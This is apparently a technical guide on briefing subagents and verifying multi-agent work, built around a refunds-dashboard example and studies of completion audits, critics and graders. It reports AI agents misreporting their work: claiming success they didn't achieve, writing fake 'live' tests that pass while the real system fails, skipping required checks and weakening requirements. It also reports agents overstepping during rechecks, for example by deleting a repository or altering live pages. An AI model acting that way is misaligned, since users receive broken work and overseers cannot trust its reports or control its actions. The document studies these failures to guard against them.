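If subagents never see the original task, as in VeriMAP, they receive only the orchestrator's paraphrase. In *Lost in Delegation*, a user asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked its subagent about the Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent correctly gave the song's release year, 2015, but the user needed the novel's. If the subagent had seen the original wording, it could have noticed the mismatch.

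Cost is a good reason not to send the orchestrator's whole history, but a weak reason to leave out the request. The refunds request is about 50 words long, and histories are far longer. Two studies measured the effect of splitting up the history. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) replayed recorded sessions as if each subtask had only the context it depended on, which saved 8% of input tokens in the shortest and 33% in the longest. *RobotUse* (2026) compared a robot-control system whose subagents return short reports with a single agent that did all the work in one conversation. The single agent used 4.9 times as many tokens, cost 2.4 times as much and succeeded slightly less often (40.8% against 45.0%).

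Extra context can also distract a subagent. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, varied how much of the orchestrator's context subagents received on 50 general-assistant tasks. The agents solved 86% of the tasks when subagents received only an instruction, 84% when they inherited all the context, and 96% when the orchestrator selected what was relevant. Selecting context solved only five or six more tasks than the alternatives, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test. The experiment varied the history of the work and didn't test whether adding the user's own message helps or harms.

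Privacy is a better reason to withhold part of the request. A request may name a customer or describe a dispute, and a subagent that searches the web could put those details into a query. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each downstream agent only the permissions its task requires and checking authorization again before every sensitive action. These controls limit what an agent may do, but a subagent can still repeat anything it has read. The orchestrator should therefore remove private details from the request before passing it on, and mark where it removed them.

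A subagent that can read the whole request may also start on another subagent's part. For example, the export subagent might read "build a page" and build the page itself. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies user-reported failures, records 498 cases (7.5%) of agents acting outside the intended scope of a task. In another 42 (0.6%), agents exceeded the user's authorization when delegating, for example by giving subagents excessive permissions. Those figures don't show whether a fuller brief makes this more likely. The brief can reduce the risk by labelling the request as background and stating where the subagent's part ends, and the harness can withhold tools that the part doesn't need.

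For most requests, it makes sense to pass on the user's full message and selected parts of the history. If the message comes with long attachments, a file path is enough for those, as long as the brief lists the pages that matter.

### What belongs in a brief

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* advises that every brief state the exact question, the permitted sources and actions, the format of the answer, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. This is sound advice, but a brief can follow all of it and still omit a rule, because the list doesn't include the user's request or the rules that apply to every part. The table adds both and shows how far anyone has tested each element.

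| Element of the brief | What it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request, word for word | A paraphrase that changes the task | No direct test; Ruan and colleagues varied the history, not the request |
| The checklist items assigned to this part, by number | Items that no subagent owns | No direct test |
| The constraints that bind every part | Rules that go missing or become optional | Sun, Wang and colleagues tested restoring a restriction's four details, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0% |
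| Exact names, formats and locations shared with other parts | Results that don't fit together | Indirect; Srivastava and colleagues plan to pass the specification as a file but haven't tested it |
| What to report back, including anything not done | Failures the orchestrator can't see | Stojanovska and colleagues tested reports of inaccessible pages, which helped GPT-5 and not gpt-oss-120b |

Permissions in the third row need particular care. *AM-Bench* (2026) advises users to separate permission to inspect something from permission to change it, and to say which changes need approval. This advice is based on its finding that agents comply less well with unclear constraints, but the paper didn't test whether following the advice helps. The advice also applies to an orchestrator briefing a subagent, which could reasonably take "use the refunds database" as permission to add a column.

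An orchestrator can also avoid a handoff by doing a small part itself. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judged a single agent efficient enough for 77 of its 166 workplace tasks and found that delegation generally raised costs. One subagent could have built both the refunds page and its download button.

### How the export brief lost R3

The orchestrator in the refunds example divided the work by type. It treated "leave out test accounts" as a rule about data, assigned it to the query, and assumed that the export would reuse the query's results. Then it wrote this brief for the export:

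> Add a CSV download to the refunds page. Use the refunds table as the source and export the 2025 totals by month and region. The file must open in a spreadsheet, and its total must match the refund records. Report when it is done.

The brief omits R3 and sends the subagent to the raw table instead of the query that filters out test accounts. A correct file, with a total of 124,000, would have failed the brief's success criterion because the raw table adds up to 131,200. The brief also leaves out the limit to managers, the ban on changing the schema and the rule about the draft.

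A corrected version might read:

> The user's full request was: "Build a page on our internal dashboard that shows monthly refund totals for 2025 by region. Leave out test accounts, use the same colours as the sales page, and let managers download the figures as CSV. Don't change the database schema, and show me a draft before you publish." Your part is R5, the CSV download, which only managers may use. Other subagents are building the query and the page, so don't change their files. Your file must give a total for each month of 2025, split by region (R1 and R2). Every refund figure delivered, including those in your file, must exclude test accounts (R3). Don't change the database schema (R6). Don't publish anything until the user has approved a draft, which only the user can do and hasn't yet done (R7). Until then, save your work to the preview version. Take the figures from the query subagent's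 result, `refunds_2025_monthly`, which has the columns `month`, `region` and `refund_total`. Don't read the refunds table directly. If the result isn't there yet, stop and tell me. When you finish, report the file's location, its total, and your evidence for each requirement above. List anything you didn't do, couldn't open or had to assume.

The new brief protects R3 twice, by stating the rule and by naming the source of the figures. If it gave only the rule, the subagent would have to work out which accounts are test accounts and might miss some. The rule is still needed in case the subagent can't find the query's result and uses the raw table instead. The wording of R7 includes the four details that Sun, Wang and colleagues restored in their damaged handoffs. The subagent also has to report the file's total, so the orchestrator can compare it with the 124,000 on the page before merging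 anything.

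## Signing off the merged result item by item

Suppose the refunds orchestrator sent the first export brief, the one without R3. All three subagents have reported success, and the orchestrator has merged their work into a preview version of the page. Before anyone calls the work complete, a checker must sign it off by marking each requirement as met and stating the evidence. The orchestrator can do this itself or give the job to a critic, a separate model instance that did none of the work. The steps are the same either way, and the next section compares the two options.

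### The steps

1. Open the saved request and the user's later changes, and compare the checklist with them. A summary or a brief won't do, because either may already contain the mistake.
2. Take the merged result as it now stands and note its version. The subagents tested their parts before the merge, which may have changed something.
3. For each item, write down what would prove it, then look for exactly that in the result. An item that applies to several parts needs evidence from each of them.
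4. Mark the item met, not met or unproven.
5. Treat an unproven item as unfinished. If the item is minor, the work can go ahead, provided the agent tells the user.
6. Compare the parts with one another wherever they present the same facts.
7. Trace backwards from everything in the result to an item that asks for it. Remove or report whatever has no such item.
8. Repair what failed, then recheck every item that the repair could have affected.

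The order in step 3 matters because a checker that starts from the evidence at hand can usually find some way to connect it to the item. The checker can mark an item "unproven" when nobody has tested it. If the only choices were "met" and "not met", the checker could easily mark an untested item "met" because it had no visible fault.

### The refunds page at its first sign-off

The table splits R5 into the download itself (R5a) and the limit to managers (R5b).

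| Item | Evidence from the preview version | Verdict | Recheck after repairing the export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, monthly totals for 2025 | The page shows 12 months, and each total matches a fresh query | Met | Only if the repair changed the shared query |
| R2, split by region | Every region in the database appears, and the regions add up to the monthly totals | Met | Only if the repair changed the shared query |
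| R3, no test accounts in any figure | The page totals 124,000 and the CSV 131,200; the extra 7,200 consists of refunds to test accounts | Not met | Yes |
| R4, colours of the sales page | The colour values on the two pages match | Met | No |
| R5a, CSV download | A manager's account downloads a file that opens in a spreadsheet | Met | Yes |
| R5b, managers only | Nobody has tried an account that isn't a manager's | Unproven | Yes |
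| R6, schema unchanged | The schema matches the copy from before the work began, and the database log shows no changes in between | Met | Yes |
| R7, draft before publication | The message log shows no draft sent to the user | Not met | Yes, because the user must see the repaired version |

The page and the export each passed their own test, so only comparing them reveals the 7,200. The orchestrator can then list the refunds counted in the CSV but not on the page and see that they all belong to test accounts.

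The check should compare the figures for each month and region as well as the totals, because two errors of opposite sign can cancel out in a total. Five regions over twelve months give 60 pairs of numbers, which a short program can compare at once.

Once the export takes its figures from the query's result, both totals will be 124,000. Comparing them is then weaker evidence for R3, because the page and the file share a source. If the query misses some older test accounts that are recognisable only by their email domain, both totals will be wrong by the same amount. The checker therefore needs a separate test for R3, such as searching the refunds behind the figures for known test domains.

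R5b requires trying to download the file from an account that should be refused. R7 comes last because there is little point in showing the user a draft with a known error. If the orchestrator changes the page after the user approves it, the approval doesn't cover the new version, so the orchestrator has to ask again.

The backward trace might reveal a manager account that the export subagent created to test the download. No item requires this account, and anyone who learned its password could read the refund figures, so the orchestrator should delete it.

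### The completion audit in Codex's goal mode

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a published version of this kind of sign-off. It arrived with goal mode in version 0.128.0 of the command-line tool on 30 April 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). Codex normally works for one turn and then waits for the user. In goal mode, the user types `/goal` and an objective, and the harness keeps starting new turns until the agent marks the goal complete, gets stuck or uses up its token budget.

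patleeman (2026), in *Codex /goal Implementation*, describes how the harness stores the objective in a database outside the conversation. Each new turn begins with a prompt that includes the stored objective and instructions for a completion audit. OpenAI keeps this prompt in the open-source Codex repository, in a file called `continuation.md`.

Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, described the audit a few days after its release. Before marking a goal complete, the agent had to:

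1. restate the objective as concrete deliverables;
2. write a checklist that maps each requirement to evidence;
3. inspect the actual files, test output and other results;
4. verify that the evidence covers the whole objective.

OpenAI explicitly ruled out indirect signs of success. Passing tests don't prove completion if the objective includes something the tests don't cover.

For the refunds request, the agent would list a page, a set of figures and a CSV file as deliverables in the first step. A draft shown to the user and an unchanged schema aren't deliverables in the same sense, so an agent that stopped there could miss R6 and R7. The second step should recover them, because it covers every explicit requirement. At the fourth step, the agent should reject the export's passing test as evidence for R3, since the test only compares the file with a table that includes test accounts.

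OpenAI has since rewritten the audit. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of the source code by 60ke, reproduces a later version in which the agent must treat completion as unproven from the start, keep the original scope, and not redefine success around the work that already exists. This version includes the line "The audit must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work."

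The rewritten prompt no longer contains an explicit request for a checklist, but the agent still has to go through the requirements one by one. For each, it decides whether the evidence proves completion, contradicts it, shows unfinished work, is too weak or is missing. Unless the evidence proves completion, the agent keeps working. The prompt also includes a warning against using a narrow check to support a broad claim, which is the mistake in the refunds export. Its list of things to verify now includes invariants (conditions that must hold throughout), a term that describes R6 well.

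Both versions depend on what the user typed after `/goal`. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide to using Codex, says the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. If the user typed only "build the refunds page with a CSV download", an agent could complete the audit correctly and still publish test-account refunds. The guide also says users can adjust constraints in follow-up messages while the goal is running. Unless the user also edits the goal, those adjustments exist only in the conversation, and compaction can remove them.

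The agent is also instructed to do the audit, but the harness doesn't enforce it. In patleeman's description, the agent ends the run by calling a tool with the status "complete", and the tool takes no evidence, so the harness can't tell a careful audit from a skipped one. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* describes a similar stopping rule: Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition. A stricter tool could require a verdict and a piece of evidence for every item and reject the call if any are missing. The evidence might still be poor, but someone else could inspect it.

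Vaughan, citing a report on GitHub, describes an early bug in which compaction in the middle of a turn could remove the audit prompt. The agent might then treat passing tests as proof of completion and close the goal. The proposed fix was to attach the prompt again after compaction, which would add 500 to 1,000 tokens.

Goal mode does keep stopping separate from finishing. When the budget runs out, the harness marks the goal as limited by its budget and uses a different prompt to have the agent summarise its progress and list what remains. The later version also lets the agent report that it is blocked, but only after the same obstacle has come up three turns in a row. This rule stops an agent from giving up at the first difficulty. It suits R7 less well, because an agent that has sent the draft may have nothing to do but wait for the user. The user can pause the goal in the meantime.

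### When the check relies on the agent's word

Agents often skip checks that exist only as instructions. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an open-source assistant whose system prompt includes a checklist for the end of every task. The agent must reread each file it changed, run the code checks, compare each user requirement with what it delivered, and delete its temporary files. If any step fails, it must keep working.

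An earlier version of the code-check rule read only "Run required checks; fix failures". Sen reviewed 91 real tasks, 10 of which changed code. In 7 of those 10, the agent had run neither of the two standard checks, which look for style errors and type errors. Ten tasks are too few for a reliable rate, but the new rule is a sensible fix. It lists the file types that trigger it and gives the exact command to run.

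The step that compares the requirements with the result is still one short sentence, with no command and no required output. Someone reading the log can see whether the agent ran a code check, but not whether it compared the request with the result. Having the agent fill in a table like the one for R1 to R7 would leave a record of that comparison.

Better wording also needs testing in real use. Another of Sen's rules required the agent to begin by reading a project file. Moving the rule to its own section and making it more forceful improved compliance in integration tests, but in 92% of the 91 real tasks the agent never read the file. In some cases it used a shell command instead of the required tool, or combined the reading with other commands. After further changes, compliance reached 100%, but again in integration tests.

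KISS Sorcar succeeded in 62.2% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with about 58% for Claude Code running on the same model. That result reflects the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the final checklist. Each run needs its own sign-off because success varied between runs of the same task. Over five attempts per task, the assistant succeeded every time on 39 of the 89 tasks and only some of the time on another 31.

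A log made by the harness is better evidence than the agent's own account. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a tool called aicov that records which lines of a codebase Codex has read. The firm built it after noticing that Codex tended not to read a whole codebase even when told to. Before a run starts, the firm also asks Codex to look for shortcuts in the draft goal, and then closes them. For R7, the message log provides the same kind of evidence as aicov.

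In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference it makes to know which requirements the result has missed. Their system writes a plan, carries it out, looks for the earliest step where the results contradict the plan, and redoes the work from there. At the end, it checks the result against all the user's constraints. The researchers compared a version in which the agent decided for itself which constraints remained unmet with one in which the benchmark's evaluator listed them exactly, without saying how to meet them.

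The table gives the scores for Claude Opus 4.6. ReAct, the baseline, is a standard agent loop without these extra steps.

| Benchmark | ReAct | PIVOT, judging itself | PIVOT, with the exact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86.0% | 89.3% | 96.2% |
| Shopping | 50.8% | 55.8% | 98.3% |
| GAIA (general questions that need tools) | 57.0% | 64.8% | 71.5% |

On the shopping tasks, the exact list raised the score by 47.5 points over the baseline, while self-judging raised it by 5. The agent could evidently fix most of its mistakes once it knew about them, but it missed many on its own. Qwen3-235B, a weaker model, scored 76.7% on these tasks with the exact list, well above Opus 4.6 judging itself.

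Zhang and colleagues describe the version with the exact list as an upper bound, since ordinary users have no such evaluator. The comparison also measures the value of a more accurate final check, not the value of having one at all. The self-judging version differs from ReAct in its planning and repair as well, so those gains can't all be attributed to the final check.

Still, the refunds checker has something close to an exact evaluator for every item that a program can test.

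### Evidence for something narrower than the item

A passing test can be genuine and still prove too little. In August 2026, a user of Codex's desktop application described an extreme case in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*. The application being tested looked up information in several sources and answered questions with citations. Codex had written hundreds of tests for it, including one named as a "live" acceptance test.

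That test never contacted the application. It used hard-coded fake components, and other tests in the same area relied on fake retrieval services and scripted replies. The "live" test checked internal routing and identifiers, but not whether the final answer was correct, whether the citations supported it, or whether a real request would finish. It passed while the same path through the real application failed.

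Sen bans such stand-ins from KISS Sorcar's tests because they hide the real dependencies, so a whole suite can pass while the system is broken. Testing without them is slower and more expensive. Sen also bans tests that only inspect the source code. In the refunds project, a test that searched the code for a test-account filter would pass because the query contains one, but it wouldn't check the export, which doesn't use that query.

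The forum user proposed a record that lists unit, integration and live tests separately. (Unit tests cover a small piece of code, and integration tests cover several pieces together.) If the unit tests pass but the live test fails, the task stays incomplete. Someone replying to the post added that a test built on fakes is evidence only for the part it actually runs. Someone later in the discussion proposed stating which components were real and which were stand-ins for each piece of evidence. By that standard, "a manager's account downloaded the file from the preview page" would be enough evidence for R5a, but "the export function turns sample rows into a CSV" would not.

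The user blamed a recurring cycle in which review subagents found internal edge cases, Codex added validation layers and tests, and compaction shortened the history. The latest findings then seemed to get more attention than the outcome the user had asked for. Codex fixed those findings and reported a component as "green" or "complete", and then another reviewer found something new.

The logs held 912 compactions across 15 task files, and eight of those files contained 861 of them. In one task with 36 compactions, messages came from 58 subagent roles. That task's later history began with a cut-off fragment of a user message, followed by status reports from subagents.

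This is one person's account of a private project, and nobody else can inspect the logs. The compaction counts come from stored records, but the link between compaction and the lost goal is the user's interpretation. A poor plan or bad reviewers could produce a similar cycle. The user also doesn't mention goal mode, so the post doesn't test the completion audit. The most useful part of the post is the description of the fake test, because any team can check its own tests for the same features.

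One reply sensibly suggested that reviewers' findings may block completion but should not become new objectives. A reviewer would then have to name the checklist item that each finding affects. For example, "The CSV includes test accounts" belongs under R3. No item in the refunds request covers "The export has no retry logic", so the orchestrator can put that finding on a separate list and offer it to the user.

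### Repairs that break other items

Fixing a failed item changes the result, so some earlier verdicts may no longer hold. Zhang and colleagues criticise methods that respond to a failed final check by replanning the whole task, because this can discard parts that were already correct. In one of their travel examples, a search for a particular restaurant failed and the resulting itinerary broke one of the user's four constraints. PIVOT kept the steps before the failed search and redid the rest, and the new itinerary met all four constraints.

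PIVOT keeps a repair only if it improves an estimate that combines success at the task, agreement between plan and results, and the number of tool calls. A repair could improve this estimate and still break one of the user's requirements, so the check against all the user's constraints comes afterwards.

The refunds error came from the export subagent's brief, which named the wrong source. The subagent could make the totals match by adding its own filter for test accounts, but the project would then have two filters, and a later change to one could bring the discrepancy back. Pointing the export at the query's result removes the cause. It also changes the file's columns and how the export reads the database, so the table lists R5a and R6 as reopened along with R3.

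The checker can record which version of the result each piece of evidence applies to. When a part changes, evidence from its earlier version becomes stale, and the item goes back to unproven. In the forum discussion, the original poster later proposed that a task should count as complete only when no required item is failed, stale or unverified. Rechecking every item after each repair is simpler when there are only seven, but a project with 200 features needs a record of which parts each item depends on.

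An agent can also make a failed item pass by weakening it. In an example from the forum discussion, the original condition is that every required source must contribute to the answer when relevant, and the new one is that a single relevant source is enough. This changes what the user will get, so the user has to approve it. Raising the number of trial questions from 20 to 50 doesn't change the promised outcome and only tests it more thoroughly.

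Repairs need a limit too. Sen's checklist has the agent rethink its approach after three failed attempts at the same fix, and the forum user wanted a cap on rounds of review and repair. Retrying won't fix some failures. Zhang and colleagues report that failures on GAIA typically came from information the agent had never found, and repeating the searches returned the same results. When the attempts run out, the item should stay marked as not met or unproven, and the final message to the user should include that status.

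### What agreement between graders shows

Some items need judgment, such as whether two slightly different blues count as "the same colours". A team may have two graders, human or model, judge these items, but high agreement between them is weaker evidence that the verdicts are right than it seems.

If each item is either met or not met, and two graders agree on a share *a* of the items, their average accuracy lies between

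(1 − *a*)/2 and (1 + *a*)/2.

When two graders disagree, exactly one of them is right, but when they agree, both may be right or both wrong. If they agree 88% of the time, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 6% to 94%. The lower end is unrealistic for competent graders, but it can't be ruled out from the agreement figure alone.

In an extreme case from Xu and colleagues' experiments, the generic verifier approved every program on BigCodeBench-Hard, including the incorrect ones. A second verifier that also approved everything would have agreed with it every time.

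Agreement also rises when most items have the same answer. Two graders who each mark a random 90% of items as met, without looking at any evidence, will still agree on 82% of items. When chance agreement is that high, 88% agreement gives a kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, of only 0.33. Checklists for nearly finished work are likely to have this problem because most of their items are met.

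Measuring accuracy requires items whose correct verdict is already known. Dash and colleagues had such items in their tests of checklists for training, so they could measure their verifiers' errors. A team can create its own by planting faults in a finished result. For the refunds page, it could put the test accounts back into the CSV or open the download to everyone, then count how many faults the graders find. It should also give the graders sound results to see how often they reject good work. The team should keep the two error rates separate, because wrongly approving R3 sends false figures to managers, while wrongly rejecting it leads to another check.

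Disagreement between graders is often a sign that a checklist item is vague. If two graders looking at the same page give different verdicts on R4, the checklist probably needs the exact colour values from the sales page.

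## Who should make the final check, and what it gains

The orchestrator has an advantage in signing off the refunds page because it already has the request, the checklist and the history of the work. But it also wrote the faulty export brief, and its context still contains the assumption behind that brief, that test accounts matter only to the query. A critic that starts from the request and the merged page doesn't have that assumption, though it takes extra compute and has to learn the project first.

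*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared both options with some cheaper ones. It tested 17 designs on seven coding models, using command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and bug fixes to real software projects from SWE-bench Verified.

### Four stages at which a harness can prompt a check

1. **Instructions at the start.** The harness adds a paragraph to the system prompt or the user's message. It tells the agent to run the finished work the way a user would, read the output and fix whatever is wrong.
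2. **Reminders during the work.** After each edit, or every third turn after the first edit, the harness tells the agent to run what it has changed, up to four times in all. Without reminders, agents followed only 6% to 14% of their editing turns with a recognisable test in a later turn. Unlike the restatement experiments described earlier, these reminders repeat an instruction to test, not the user's request.
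3. **A self-check at the end.** When the agent tries to finish, the harness sends it back once. Some designs ask it to reread or run its work. Others tell it that an automated check has found the task incomplete, although no such check took place.
4. **Independent review.** A critic, running on a different model from the agent, starts in a fresh context with the task, the agent's changes and access to the live workspace. It runs its own tests without altering the work, then reports any faults. The agent makes repairs, and the harness accepts the next version without another review.

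Two of the self-check designs also intervene if the agent is still working after 80% of its time, which leaves some time for repairs.

### Average gains and costs

The agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks without an added check. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of check added, averaged over the seven models, and the cost as a multiple of the cost without a check.

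| Kind of check | Terminal-Bench gain | Cost | SWE-bench Verified gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during the work (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
| Self-check that asks for rereading or running (5) | +0.7 to +4.8 | 1.13× for the best | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.20× for the best |
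| Self-check that rejects the work (3) | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
| Independent review (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

Comparing only the best designs makes self-checks look slightly too good, because there were eight self-check designs and only four for independent review. Averaged over all designs, self-checks added 3.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.6 on SWE-bench Verified, while independent review added 7.7 and 5.4. Independent review also lowered scores less often, in 5 of 56 combinations of model, design and benchmark, compared with 27 of 112 for self-checks.

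A rejection adds many steps because it gives the agent nothing specific to fix. After a rejection worded as a user message, the agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps on Terminal-Bench, depending on the model, and changed files in 86% to 96% of runs. When the harness prompted them to inspect their changes, they typically took 4 to 6 steps. A critic's report identifies the fault, so the agent can start repairing it immediately.

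Review was cheap partly because the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs about a sixth as much per input token as the most expensive models doing the work. A team that used its strongest model as the critic would pay more.

### How certain the differences are

The samples were small. The researchers selected 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and started with 30 from SWE-bench Verified, and each model attempted each task three times. The published percentages are consistent with slightly fewer tasks: 28 on Terminal-Bench (25 for one model) and 29 on SWE-bench Verified. By that count, each average covers about 580 runs on Terminal-Bench and 609 on SWE-bench Verified, and the best critic's 0.4-point lead on SWE-bench Verified would be a difference of two runs.

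Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report no error bars. If every run were independent, the standard error of an average gain would be between 2.5 and 3 points. The uncertainty about gains on other tasks could well be larger, because all the runs use the same 30 or so tasks. Gains of 7 points or more are therefore unlikely to be chance, but the study can't establish which of the four critics is best or that review beats the best self-check.

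Much of the gain on SWE-bench Verified also comes from one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, whose score rose by 13.8 to 20.7 points with independent review. Without it, the four review designs gained 1.9 to 4.8 points on average, while the best self-check gained 6.7. The case for independent review over self-checks is stronger on Terminal-Bench, and stronger on cost than on accuracy.

### A critic finds a wrong assumption

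In a Terminal-Bench task called regex-log, the agent has to write a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that picks out dates from log lines containing an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that found the date only if it came after the address, although the task had no such condition.

In the run without an added check, the agent tested its pattern on 39 examples, and the pattern passed every test. But the tests made the same assumption about the order as the pattern did, so they couldn't catch an error in that assumption. The agent reported success, but the benchmark's grader failed the work.

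In the run with a critic, the agent made the same mistake and again declared the work finished. The critic, which had only the task and the changes, listed eight requirements and tested a line with the date before the IP address, "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1". The pattern didn't match anything in it. The critic marked one requirement as unmet and sent back the failing line with an explanation.

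The agent's first repair didn't work either. It had the failing case, so it could see this and kept debugging until the pattern handled dates on both sides of the address. The final version passed the grader.

In another run of the same task, MiniMax-M2.5 found this fault without a critic. The harness told the agent that its work was incomplete but gave no reason. The agent ran 26 more tests, which all passed, then tried putting the date first, noticed the failure and reread the requirement. It repaired the pattern and passed. The critic's advantage was that it reported a specific failing example, while the rejected agent had to guess what might be wrong.

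The export subagent's test had the same weakness. A critic that worked out the expected total from the user's request would get 124,000 and notice that the CSV doesn't match.

### A recheck spoils working software

The git-multibranch task shows how checking can do damage. The agent has to set up a server for a repository with two branches, `main` and `dev`. Pushing to either branch must publish that branch's page at its own web address, and each page must contain specified text.

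Kimi-K2.7-Code set up the server, tested it and reported that it worked. The harness then prompted it to check again by running the system as a real user would. The agent wrote a test script, added lines such as "unique main" to the pages, and pushed them to the live branches. The server published the changes correctly, but the agent never restored the required text, and its final message described the altered page as the result. The grader failed the agent's work.

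The run without the extra check also included live tests, but the agent reset the pages to the exact wording before finishing, and it passed. One run of each kind doesn't show how often rechecking causes such damage. But Qwen3.7-Max had a similar accident on the same task after being told at the start to test its work. It deleted the repository to prepare for another test, then failed to rebuild everything correctly.

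The critic's instructions forbid any change to the finished work and allow temporary test files only outside it. That reduces the risk but also limits what the critic can test, since it can't push a trial commit to a live branch. A disposable copy of the whole system would avoid the problem.

An instruction to "run it the way it really gets used" could lead the agent to publish the refunds page to test publishing, which would break R7. The checker should test a preview copy instead.

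To be useful, a review must also leave time for repairs. In another Terminal-Bench task, a critic correctly found that cancelled jobs weren't cleaning up after themselves, but the agent hit its 45-minute limit before it finished the repair.

### What the self-checks left out

None of the self-check prompts requires an item-by-item audit like the one in the previous section. The closest one instructs the agent to reread every change and look for "mistakes, missed requirements, or edge cases". The agent starts from its changes, so it could easily overlook a requirement that led to no change. Other prompts instruct it to run the work, or only to keep going.

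The critic's instructions are much more detailed. It has to list every requirement in the task, weight each from 1 to 3, test each on the real product, and return a verdict with evidence for every one. It must also treat an inconclusive test as a failure to confirm and consider whether it has repeated the agent's mistake.

The comparison therefore changes at least four things at once: the critic has a fresh context, runs on a different model, works from a checklist and can't approve the work without evidence. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recommend against self-checks at completion because of their cost. That advice fits the eight prompts they tested, but it doesn't settle whether the Codex completion audit is useful, because that self-check does go through the requirements.

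The study also doesn't isolate the value of rereading the request. The critics both read the task and ran the software, and the regex-log critic needed to do both. The tasks state their requirements explicitly, and a single agent does the main work, so no brief can omit a rule and there are no separately built parts to reconcile. A more direct test for a team would give two critics the same tools and merged result, but give one the user's request and the other only the briefs. On the refunds page, only the first critic would have a reason to look for test accounts in the CSV.

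### Whether the critic should see the worker's claims

A critic can learn from a worker's log where to look, but can also be persuaded by it that the work is fine. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues varied what critics saw and how they were instructed. Some critics saw only the task and the changes, while others also saw the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. In each group, "task-first" critics based their checklists on the task alone, while "claim-guided" critics also turned the agent's assumptions and claims into items to disprove.

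| What the critic saw | Approach | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench Verified gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | Task-first | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Task and changes | Claim-guided | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task, changes and full record | Task-first | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Task, changes and full record | Claim-guided | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Neither approach has a clear advantage. The task-first approach gained more in three of the four comparisons, but the differences are no more than 2.2 points, and one of them reverses when final scores are compared instead of gains. On Terminal-Bench, when the critics had only the changes to read, the claim-guided critic's runs ended with a higher score (62.7% against 62.0%). Its gain is smaller only because the paper compares it with a higher baseline.

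Giving the critic the full record helped on Terminal-Bench, made little consistent difference on SWE-bench Verified, and raised the critic's own cost by 29% to 43%. It seemed to hurt on a third benchmark of 18 visual tasks, such as games and 3D scenes, where human raters blindly compared each result with the unaided agent's version. The net preference for reviewed results (the share of wins minus the share of losses) was 21.2 points when the critic saw only the changes and 13.2 when it saw the full record. These rose to 23.8 and 21.6 when the critic had to look at the rendered result. The self-check scored only 2.7. But one model, Qwen3.8-Max, gained between 71 and 92 points from review, which pulled up all four critic averages.

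*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of the worker's own account. The researchers had 27 models judge 1,019 recorded runs of agents that use computers through the screen, and compared the verdicts with careful human labels. About two-thirds of the judges' errors came from accepting an incomplete task. On a set of especially deceptive runs, which often ended with the agent claiming a success it hadn't achieved, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time, about the same as a judge that rejected everything.

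Yet the judges' accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average when they lost the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, and by only 1.8 when they lost the reasoning alone. They couldn't run anything themselves and had only a few screenshots, so they needed the log more than a critic with access to the workspace would. It seems sensible to give a critic the request, the result and a log of actions, and to leave out the worker's reasoning and its claim of success. For the refunds page, the critic could then see which table the export read without first seeing the worker's claim of "totals verified".

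### Fresh context or a different model

A critic may do better because it starts fresh or because it is a different model. Models judge their own work more leniently in some settings. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated their own code patches as more correct in the conversation that produced them than in a new one.

Finding faults is harder than giving a lower rating, and a fresh start is less certain to help with it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

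| Review by the same model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Fresh session, with the original request too | 23.8% |
| First review in the session that produced the work | 27.1% |
| Second review in that session | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old session, but its lead over a first review in the old session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). That lead would have been statistically significant if Song had not excluded one run of same-session reviews with unverifiable records.

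Reviewers who saw the request scored lower, but this is weak evidence for leaving it out. The difference could be chance (p = 0.057), and most of the planted errors were faults such as wrong facts and contradictions, which a reviewer can spot without the request. A reviewer would need the request to spot the problem in the CSV with test accounts.

Song then added reviewers from other developers in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). One fresh review by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had no advantage over Claude reviewing its own work.

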